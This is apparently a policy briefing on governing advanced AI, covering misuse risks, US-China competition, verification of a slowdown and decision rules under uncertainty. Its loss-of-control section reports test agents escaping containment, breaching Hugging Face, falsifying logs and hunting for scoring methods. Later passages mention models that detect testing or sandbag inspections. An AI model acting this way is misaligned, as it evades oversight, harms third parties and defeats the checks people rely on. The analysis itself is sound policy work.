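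This trial is the strongest evidence against the fear of AI-trained amateurs, but that evidence is limited. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

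The models date from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. The trial also tested only beginners, and AI might help a trained biologist more, because a biologist can tell when a model's answer is wrong. On the other hand, the researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of the participants with AI to complete the core tasks and 12% of those without it. They misjudged both how hard the work was and how much AI would help. An advisory group should therefore ask for a larger trial with current models, repeated regularly, rather than rely on expert opinion.

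Cyberattacks don't need a laboratory, and an AI agent can carry them out itself. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that AI models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Some models could do tasks that normally need ten years of experience, which in effect gives a beginner access to expert skills. Defenders can use the same models, but a small hospital with old software may take months to install a security patch that a large bank installs overnight.

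### Artificial entities

The fourth problem is loss of control. In Mitre's account, an AI system that is very good at programming escapes from its developers' computers and acts across the internet in ways they did not intend. In the extreme case, it resists attempts to turn it off because that would stop it from achieving its goals.

In 2026 AI agents escaped from their test environments, though nobody has shown that they resisted being turned off. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws when they got out of the closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they spent about two and a half days. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters.

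Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and believed they were looking for the test's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR, which investigated separately, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. OpenAI later disclosed that they had also accessed four other public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

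Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic was also affected. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described more unauthorised actions by both companies' agents during security evaluations. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

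On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

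The complaint also describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but staff did not stop the run for another two hours.

According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that all large developers face these risks. OpenAI has added ways to halt dangerous tasks and a team that responds to incidents around the clock.

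### What the incidents show about more capable systems

In the July incident, agents attacked Hugging Face without any person telling them to, which shows that agents can pursue a task by means nobody authorised. The incident also shows that a leading developer's containment can fail without the developer noticing at once. Both are reasons to worry about more capable agents, which would find more ways to escape and could do more damage afterwards.

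But the conditions were unusual, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to break into systems, mostly with a research model that had reduced safeguards. Hacking software that attacks the wrong target is less alarming than an accounting program that starts hacking. Trying hard to get a good score is enough to explain most of the agents' behavior, without assuming they had a lasting wish for power or survival.

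It is therefore hard to predict what more capable systems would do. They might understand better which actions their developers would forbid, and companies are improving their monitoring. But the systems might also be better at avoiding detection, so a fall in reported incidents could mean that agents were behaving better or hiding violations better. A group could tell these apart by asking companies to plant known violations in their records and report what share their monitors catch. If the monitors miss half of the planted violations, a low incident count is weak evidence that agents are behaving well.

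The group would also need to know the total number of runs, including those without incidents. Eighty failures in a thousand runs would be terrible. Eighty in ten million might be tolerable for a harmless test, but not for a system connected to a power grid.

In the recorded version of his testimony, Mitre asked the government to prepare plans for a loss of control and for a surprise Chinese breakthrough. A small-scale loss of control has since happened, and the government still has no law requiring every developer to report such an incident.

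### Why rivals speed up

Mitre's fifth problem is that governments may act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. American officials have described the AI race as winner-take-all. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November, using his government's term for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

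Two countries with these beliefs can end up in a race that neither wants. The table gives invented numbers for how much each country values each outcome, with country A's value first.

| | B goes slowly | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by speeding up and 3 by going slowly. If B speeds up, A gets 1 by speeding up and 0 by going slowly. A therefore does better by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both speed up and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly.

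The result changes if the countries believe that racing is dangerous in itself. Suppose any race carries a 20% chance of a disaster worth −10 to both countries, whichever of them causes it. Speeding up alone is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2, which is less than the 3 each country gets if both go slowly. Each would now prefer to go slowly if it trusted the other to do the same. But if it expected the other to race, it would still race, because racing would give it −1.2 and holding back would give it −2. Since neither country would have to be persuaded to give up a prize, each would only need to prove to the other that it was going slowly.

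The benefit of inventing AI first may also be smaller than politicians think. If using AI well matters more than inventing it first, as Mitre's second problem implies, a country that comes second may lose little. If its payoff in the table were 2 instead of 0, it would do better to keep going slowly when its rival sped up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed a different way to remove the prize. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could first spy on it, then secretly spoil its training runs, and finally attack its power supply or data centres. A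 country that expected sabotage would have little reason to try.

The proposal partly describes the present situation, because the great powers can already spy on and damage one another's computer systems. Under the proposal, countries would try to reduce the risk of war by making clear which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been unmistakable. With AI, a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about how far a rival's research had got. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised a similar objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence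 Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Deterrence fails if spies miss a project, and they could start a needless war if they mistake an ordinary data centre for one.

Sabotage might not work either. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying one data centre may delay the developer by only weeks.

Supporters reply that a frightened government would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreeing on limits beforehand is safer. This is a good argument for discussing limits with China, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined country. Deterrence also doesn't help people control superintelligence once somebody has built it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang himself, in a November 2026 essay, found it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than they were.

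### What inspectors would have to measure

Inspectors who wanted to verify a slowdown would probably start with chips, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them, along with enough electricity to be hard to hide. Suppose two countries agreed that no training run could use more than 10²⁷ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would need

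10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 290 days, to reach the limit. Inspectors who knew the number of chips and how long they had been running could therefore rule out a larger run.

A fixed limit would become less useful over time. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after three years the same data centre could produce an equally capable model in about 36 days, well within the limit. Inspectors would have to lower the limit regularly, and so would also need to measure how quickly algorithms were improving.

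They would also need to know what the chips were doing. The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run agents that do AI research. Knowing where the chips are isn't enough, because a company can rent computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

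Measuring capability directly would avoid some of these problems but create others. A deal to halve the pace might allow a gain of 7 points a year on Epoch's index instead of 14. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, yet its estimates of how much the company had accelerated ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With errors that large, inspectors could hardly distinguish a country that had halved its pace from one that had not slowed at all. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, or hide its best model from the inspectors.

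A pilot programme at OpenAI shows how much access a willing company will give. Four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will get access to experimental models, training data and source code, Inc. Russia reports. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets. Such limits would hinder an inspector who suspects cheating and needs to see what the other side has not offered to show.

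Employees could report what inspectors miss. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the freedom to raise concerns about risk without retaliation. They argued that companies knew much more about their systems' dangers than they were required to tell governments. A law protecting whistleblowers would help verify a slowdown in the United States, but Chinese employees would take a far greater risk by talking to foreigners.

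Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. In the first table, a country that secretly speeds up gets 4 if it isn't caught, and 1 if its rival finds out and speeds up too. With a one-in-three chance of discovery, cheating yields an average of ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 3, which is no better than keeping the agreement. But if winning were worth 40 instead of 4, the chance of discovery would have to be about 95% to remove the advantage of cheating. Inspections that deter a country seeking a modest lead would therefore not deter one that believes the winner takes everything.

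### The American and Chinese dialogue

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both but said only that it "respects" the American wording.

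Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

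The new agreement covers far more than the one from 2024 but is much less clear. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is "involved", even if she has no time to check any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The dialogue could address this by listing the decisions a person must make and how much time they need to make them.

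The incident channel needs similar detail. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. The July break-in would have fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

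Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. If Bonta is right that OpenAI made public only about a third of its incidents, the US government may not know about the incidents it is supposed to report to China.

The dialogue has not ended the competition. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. But a channel for incidents doesn't require either side to slow down or trust the other much, so it is a realistic place to start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

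### Whether developers should slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace among companies, and then cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him.

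The case for pacing is that AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it. Developers would use the extra time to repair failures like those of 2026 before they built systems that could do far more damage. An unnecessary slowdown would delay the benefits of AI by a year or two, and people could die waiting if those benefits include new medicines. But people may never get the benefits if they permanently lose control of AI.

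Some politicians want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 23 September to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, and he wants a treaty prohibiting superintelligence.

One objection is that extra time helps only if companies use it for safety. A company could slow its releases and use the time to sell more of its existing products. A good proposal would therefore name the safeguards that must be working before development speeds up again. Critics may also suspect frontier companies of trying to hold back everyone behind them, although Anthropic would also be giving up some growth.

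On the day Sanders introduced his bill, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected the calls for a slowdown, saying "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." On this view, China would keep developing AI while the United States waited, and a government that Americans have much less reason to trust would gain the military advantage. Bessent adds that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against AI cyberattacks. Trump has also emphasised the economic cost, saying in November that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

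The Pentagon's argument is strong against an American slowdown that China doesn't join, especially if nobody can verify what China is doing. It is much weaker against a joint slowdown, which Amodei's third step leads to. Bessent said that any AI attack people see comes from Chinese models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

How much the United States could safely slow down depends on the size of its lead. Suppose China is six months behind and progressing at the same speed. If American developers halved their pace and China kept its own, China would catch up in a year. If some of China's progress comes from copying American models, as the White House claims, the lead would last longer, because slower American progress would also slow China. A slowdown that is acceptable to someone who thinks the lead is three years could seem reckless to someone who thinks it is two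 months.

Officials rarely say which of these they believe. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in chips, while McGuire thinks China is close enough in AI that it believes it can catch up. An advisory group should ask the intelligence agencies to estimate the US lead in months, with a range, and the share of China's progress that depends on American work.

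## Choosing policy when probabilities are disputed

Even a good estimate of the American lead in AI would be a range, perhaps from two months to two years. The President would still have to decide whether to slow AI development, prepare for trouble or carry on as before. An advisory group that only describes possible futures leaves him to choose by instinct. It also makes carrying on look neutral, but that is a policy too and could be very harmful if AI turns out to be dangerous. So the group has to compare policies and explain which assumptions favour each one.

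### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose the group is comparing three policies. "Wait" means doing nothing new until the evidence is clearer. "Prepare" means hiring experts, requiring companies to report incidents and drafting emergency rules. "Restrict" means limiting the training of more capable models now. The table gives each policy's loss under slow, steady and abrupt AI progress, using invented figures from 0 (no loss) to 100 (catastrophe). The last four columns apply the decision rules, with the lowest figure in bold.

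| Policy | Slow | Steady | Abrupt | Largest loss | Largest regret | Expected loss, 10% chance of abrupt | Expected loss, 1% chance of abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 16 | **2.8** |
| Prepare | 5 | 8 | 45 | 45 | **20** | **9.9** | 5.7 |
| Restrict | 30 | 20 | 25 | **30** | 30 | 26.5 | 29.1 |

A very cautious official would compare only each policy's largest possible loss and choose to restrict, because that policy never loses more than 30. This rule needs no probabilities, but it gives a remote danger the same weight as a likely one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this kind of argument. The proposal would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Its supporters accept these drawbacks because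 they think a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

The answer also depends on which futures the group lists. If the group added a future in which a rival ignores the limits, restricting might lose 90 in that future and preparing only 60, so the cautious official would then prepare.

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. If progress is abrupt, restricting is the best policy, with a loss of 25. Preparing has a loss of 45, so its regret is 20, and waiting has a regret of 75. If progress is slow, restricting has a regret of 30 because waiting has a loss of zero. An official who wants the policy whose largest regret is smallest therefore prepares. This rule suits people who expect to be asked at a later inquiry what they could have done better.

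However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a member proposes a total ban on AI, with losses of 60, 50 and 5. The lowest possible loss under abrupt progress is now 5, so the regret from preparing rises to 40, while the largest regret from restricting stays at 30. The group would then switch from preparing to restricting, even though it rejects the ban.

Expected loss is the sum of the losses in each future, each multiplied by that future's probability. If the probabilities of slow, steady and abrupt progress are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, preparing has an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 45, or 9.9, the lowest of the three options. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, waiting has the lowest expected loss, at 2.8.

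In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI risk. They see no record of similar events and no precise model from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

When members dispute the probabilities, the group has good reason not to rely on one set of them, but it can still work out how far they would have to move to change its advice. If slow progress is twice as likely as steady progress, preparing has the lowest expected loss for any chance of abrupt progress up to about 51%. A member who puts that chance at 2% and a member who puts it at 45% can then support the same policy without settling their disagreement. If slow progress is ten times as likely as steady progress, waiting is best until the chance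 of abrupt progress reaches about 6%, so the same disagreement would affect the group's advice.

These calculations are only as reliable as the loss estimates. If waiting lost 10,000 instead of 100 under abrupt progress, its expected loss at a 1% chance of abrupt progress would be about 102, making waiting the worst choice. *Radical Optionality*, an essay urging governments to pay now for more ways to respond later, relies on stakes this large. It argues that if transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, almost anything that even slightly improves the outcome is worth its cost. But this reasoning would justify thousands of projects at once, and officials often don't know whether a project would improve or worsen the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor make this last point about restrictions on AI, which they think might increase the risk of catastrophe.

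They also object that a single scale of losses treats restrictions on freedom as the same kind of loss as any other. Requiring a licence to develop AI restricts people who may reasonably reject the beliefs behind the requirement, whereas a grant for better cyberdefences restricts nobody. The group could address this by listing restrictions on freedom separately, so that officials can decide how much weight to give them.

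### Testing a plan until it fails

Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It has four main steps:

1. Officials and analysts list the goals, the available policies and the uncertainties, and build a computer model that connects them.
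2. The analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without saying how likely each one is.
3. They search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, run it again and show officials what the extra protection would cost.

Only then do officials have to judge whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to justify the cost.

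RAND tried this in the 2000s with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier east of Los Angeles. Analysts tested the agency's long-term plan against hundreds of futures. The plan did badly mainly when rainfall declined, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less water than expected soaked into the ground. People could see this weakness without agreeing on a single climate forecast, and the agency could reduce it by saving more water and storing more storm water underground.

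An AI group can copy the order of the steps. "How likely is it that a rival copies our best model within six months?" is much easier to answer than "What will AI do to the world?" But the water agency had decades of rainfall records and a good understanding of how water moves. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI systems, companies and governments will affect one another. If the group ran a poor model ten thousand times, the charts would look impressive but the advice based on them would be bad.

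For *AI Preparedness*, the think tank CFG used people's judgement instead of a computer model. Evaluators scored more than 40 European policies for urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance in five AI scenarios, and kept 20. They flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three of them saw a serious downside in a particular scenario. One of the 20 is a single European capital market, which CFG considers critical if a few companies dominate AI but less urgent if progress slows.

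A ministry could repeat this exercise in a few weeks. It is a weaker test than the water agency's, though, because the evaluators' favourite policies got extra weight and a plausible idea can score well in every scenario even if it has a flaw nobody has found. CFG also warns that the 20 policies work as a system and that carrying out only some of them could fail. Yet it rates the capital market reform as very urgent, hard to carry out and politically difficult. A set of policies that depends on such a reform is less robust than the individual scores suggest.

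### Planning the next step in advance

Adaptive pathways are plans that change as conditions change. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using water management in the Rhine Delta as their example. Planners first set goals, such as protecting a town from flooding. For each possible action, they work out its tipping point, the conditions under which it would no longer meet those goals. They then map the order in which one action could follow another, choose the first steps, and monitor for signs that the next action is needed.

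Climate Change Post compares the result to a subway map on which planners change lines at the tipping points. It reports that the Dutch government's Delta Programme adopted the approach. In an example from PIK's *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, the possible actions are raising dikes, broadening them and retreating from the land. The map also helps planners avoid early steps that block later ones. For instance, a town that allows houses right behind its dike may never be able to broaden the dike.

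A pathway for AI might start with compulsory incident reports. If developers kept losing control of their agents, the government would require outside tests before companies used new models internally. If those tests also failed to prevent serious incidents, the government would stop certain kinds of training. To keep that third step possible, it would have to pass the necessary law at the beginning and make sure from then on that inspectors could tell what a data centre was doing.

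Governments can lose some options by waiting. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh argues that a deal with China gets harder to verify every year, because China makes more of its own chips and the world has more chips to track. If a government waits for a later tipping point to start negotiating, it may be impossible to verify an agreement by then.

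The Dutch have an easier problem because they can measure the sea with a gauge, and announcing a threshold doesn't affect the sea level. The sea also rises slowly. If it rises by 5 millimetres a year and a new dike takes 20 years to build, engineers can safely start when the water is 10 centimetres below the danger level. AI capability has been growing exponentially, which calls for a much earlier start.

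### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a prepared policy. Suppose the policy takes L months to put in place and AI capability doubles every d months. Between the trigger and the policy taking effect, capability will grow by a factor of 2^(L/d). To have the policy ready in time, the government must therefore set the trigger at

danger level × 2^(−L/d)

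The table uses doubling times of four and seven months, both of which analysts have estimated for AI task horizons.

| Time needed to put the policy in place | Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4% of the danger level | 17% |
| 3 months | 59% | 74% |

For example, a government might decide that AI becomes dangerous when agents can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. If its policy takes 18 months to put in place and the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, it should start work when agents reach about 7 hours. METR measured a model at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, so that government should already have started. If task length doubles every seven months instead, the trigger for starting would be 28 hours.

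The plan can fail if officials get the doubling time wrong. If they assume seven months and set the trigger at 17% of the danger level, but the real doubling time is four months, AI will reach the danger level about 10 months after the trigger. The policy needs 18 months to take effect, and by then AI would be at almost four times the danger level.

Preparing early is safer than trying to predict the doubling time exactly. If Congress has already passed the law and the agency has trained its inspectors, the remaining work might take three months instead of 18. The government could then wait until AI was at more than half the danger level, when it would know far more about the risk. Marsh proposes this kind of preparation for data centres. The government would develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. It would also test the equipment at small sites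 and train people to install it. If the United States and China later agreed to limit training, companies could keep serving customers instead of unplugging their chips.

### False alarms and tests that stop working

A trigger at 4% of the danger level will sometimes go off when no danger is coming, because progress may stall long before it reaches 100%. Suppose that out of every 1,000 situations like this one, 50 lead to abrupt, dangerous progress and 950 to slow, harmless progress. A test that goes off in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones would produce 45 real alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false even though the test is fairly good.

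It could still make sense to respond. Based on the losses in the first table, restricting AI instead of waiting reduces losses by 75 in each dangerous case and increases them by 30 in each harmless one. Responding to all 140 alarms would prevent losses of 45 × 75, or 3,375, and add losses of 95 × 30, or 2,850. But if a government restricts AI after two false alarms, companies and voters may resist the third time, when the danger is real. A more limited first response, such as sending in more inspectors, would protect the government's credibility while it checks the alarm.

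Missed alarms are harder to notice. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in Asterisk, supporters of both views thought AI might reach top scores on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, a trigger based on that test can't detect further progress.

Some models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If crossing a threshold means expensive new duties, developers also have a motive to hide their best models or make them do badly on tests, as they would under a treaty.

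The group should therefore give each trigger an expiry date and a backup measure. The backup for a test score could be the number of times agents escape their test environments, or the share of research work that AI does without help. A company can manipulate these figures too, but it would have trouble keeping several false measures consistent for long.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments often have to choose a policy before they have good evidence that they need it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on the work of more than 100 experts and has an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin explains, AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks and how to reduce them appears slowly. A country that acts early can end up with rules that don't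 work or that it never needed, but waiting can leave people unprotected.

Both mistakes have happened with earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted access to encrypted messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide. Courts and later officials undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. On the other hand, early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could shut down leading websites. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier government action on cybersecurity might plausibly have reduced the harm.

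Waiting also doesn't guarantee better evidence. If the allegations in California's lawsuit about OpenAI's unreported incidents are true, a government that waited for published incidents would have underestimated the problem. Requiring developers to report incidents partly resolves the dilemma, because it places little burden on them and shows whether stricter rules are necessary.

The first table gives a rough value for such evidence. With a 10% chance of abrupt progress, preparing has an expected loss of 9.9. If officials could learn beforehand which future was coming, they would choose the best policy for it, and the expected loss would fall to 4.9. Perfect evidence would therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 5 points, and only if it arrived before they had to choose. Waiting for it would be worse than preparing now, since waiting has an expected loss of 16.

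An "if-then" rule reduces the risk of acting too early, because the government passes it now but applies it only after a trigger. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule for AI that does AI research. If a company's automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage the company to move computing power and staff to safety research, defences or products for customers. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the threshold could accept the rule, since they would expect it never to take effect.

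That makes agreement easier but postpones the argument over where to set the threshold. Sceptics will want it high, so that ordinary progress doesn't trigger it, while people worried about an abrupt jump will want it low, to allow time to respond. Fist and colleagues would leave the exact level to later analysis.

### Two opposite programmes

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual change, want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology* divides their proposals into four groups. One would protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Another would build knowledge through research funding, transparency rules and more technical experts in government. A third includes early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, whistleblower protection and help for people who defend computer networks.

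They call these three groups of policies "no regret" because the policies would help whatever happens to AI. "Low-regret", the term Fist and colleagues use for their own 23 proposals, is more accurate, since money spent on a warning system that proves unnecessary could have gone elsewhere.

The fourth group consists of competition between developers, open-weight models, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend them for now, as long as governments are ready to change course.

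The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform the world soon and wants governments to slow it down. In July 2026 it published its recommendation as a scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries control new chips, locate existing ones and audit data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

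The AI Futures Project's staff had earlier compared this "Plan A" with three alternatives. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year over China and uses it for safety research. In Plan C, the race is left to companies that care somewhat about safety, and in Plan D, the leading company doesn't care about it. Marsh thought Plan A was by far the safest but also the least likely, so he recommended early steps that should help under all four plans, including a temporary congressional committee on AGI and a register of the world's advanced AI chips.

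Both programmes look for robust policies, but they test them against different futures. In all four of Marsh's plans, somebody is trying to build AGI or superintelligence and may well succeed soon. A chip register looks valuable in all of them, but it would be expensive and of little use if AI progress stalled for thirty years. Supporting open-weight models, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, makes sense in most futures where AI spreads gradually, but could be disastrous in one where it doesn't. Before accepting that a policy is robust, an advisory group should ask which futures its proponents left out.

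### What both sides accept

Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project wrote the joint essay in Asterisk with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together. They agreed on far more than one would expect from their forecasts.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Make leading developers disclose safety measures and admit independent auditors | Support | Support |
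| Protect whistleblowers and outside researchers | Support | Support |
| Build technical expertise in government | Support | Support |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems by itself | Support | Support |
| Watch for rapid AI progress in secret | Support | Support |
| Restrict exports of AI chips | A modest step that does little to stop misuse | Staff disagree |
| Limit who can develop the most powerful AI | Mostly oppose | Central to Plan A |

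The first five measures are the obvious place for an advisory group to start. The two sides support them for different reasons, so the case for them doesn't depend on either forecast being right. For example, an auditor could discover that a company's hiring software is biased or that its newest model is hiding its abilities.

The agreement has already held through one change of forecast. In November 2025, everyone involved expected that AI able to match the best people at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project later forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That is a narrower achievement, but the new forecast makes the earlier one look less secure and makes audits more urgent.

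The two sides agree less on transparency than the table suggests. Both want companies to reveal their models' abilities, safety methods and incidents, but Plan A goes much further. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares four approaches and prefers "total research transparency", even though this would give up the protection of secret algorithms. Fist and colleagues also want much more disclosure, but they would withhold some breakthroughs that foreign rivals don't have.

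Agreement among researchers hasn't produced much law either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on shared proposals such as audits and transparency. They blame the government's difficulty in passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies. This is a serious weakness in their own policy of resilience, which requires the government to do all three.

### Where they truly conflict

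The main conflict is over limits on who can develop powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits can't last, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think limits are dangerous, because if the world relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect thousands of products and a single leak could defeat the whole system. Governments would then need ever more intrusive rules to keep control.

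The AI Futures Project replies that resilience won't be enough against AI that is smarter than its operators. In the joint essay, its members accept that monitoring and other controls can manage weaker systems, but they expect these controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that governments can set some risks aside as "speculative". A country that prepares only for proven dangers would have no defence against the first AI system that escaped for good.

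The case for a restriction depends heavily on how long it would delay misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so keeping the private ones from the public would delay misuse by only a few months. If hospitals need 18 months to strengthen their computer systems, that delay can't protect them by itself. But this argument is about models that companies have already built. Plan A would stop companies from building more capable ones, which could delay misuse by years if both countries kept to the deal.

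The deal might not hold. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if it collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Suppose a lasting deal would cut the risk of catastrophe to 2%, with these invented figures for the alternatives:

| | Risk without a deal | Risk if a deal collapses | Chance of lasting that makes the deal worthwhile |
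|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 60% | Over 86% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 99% | Over 9% |

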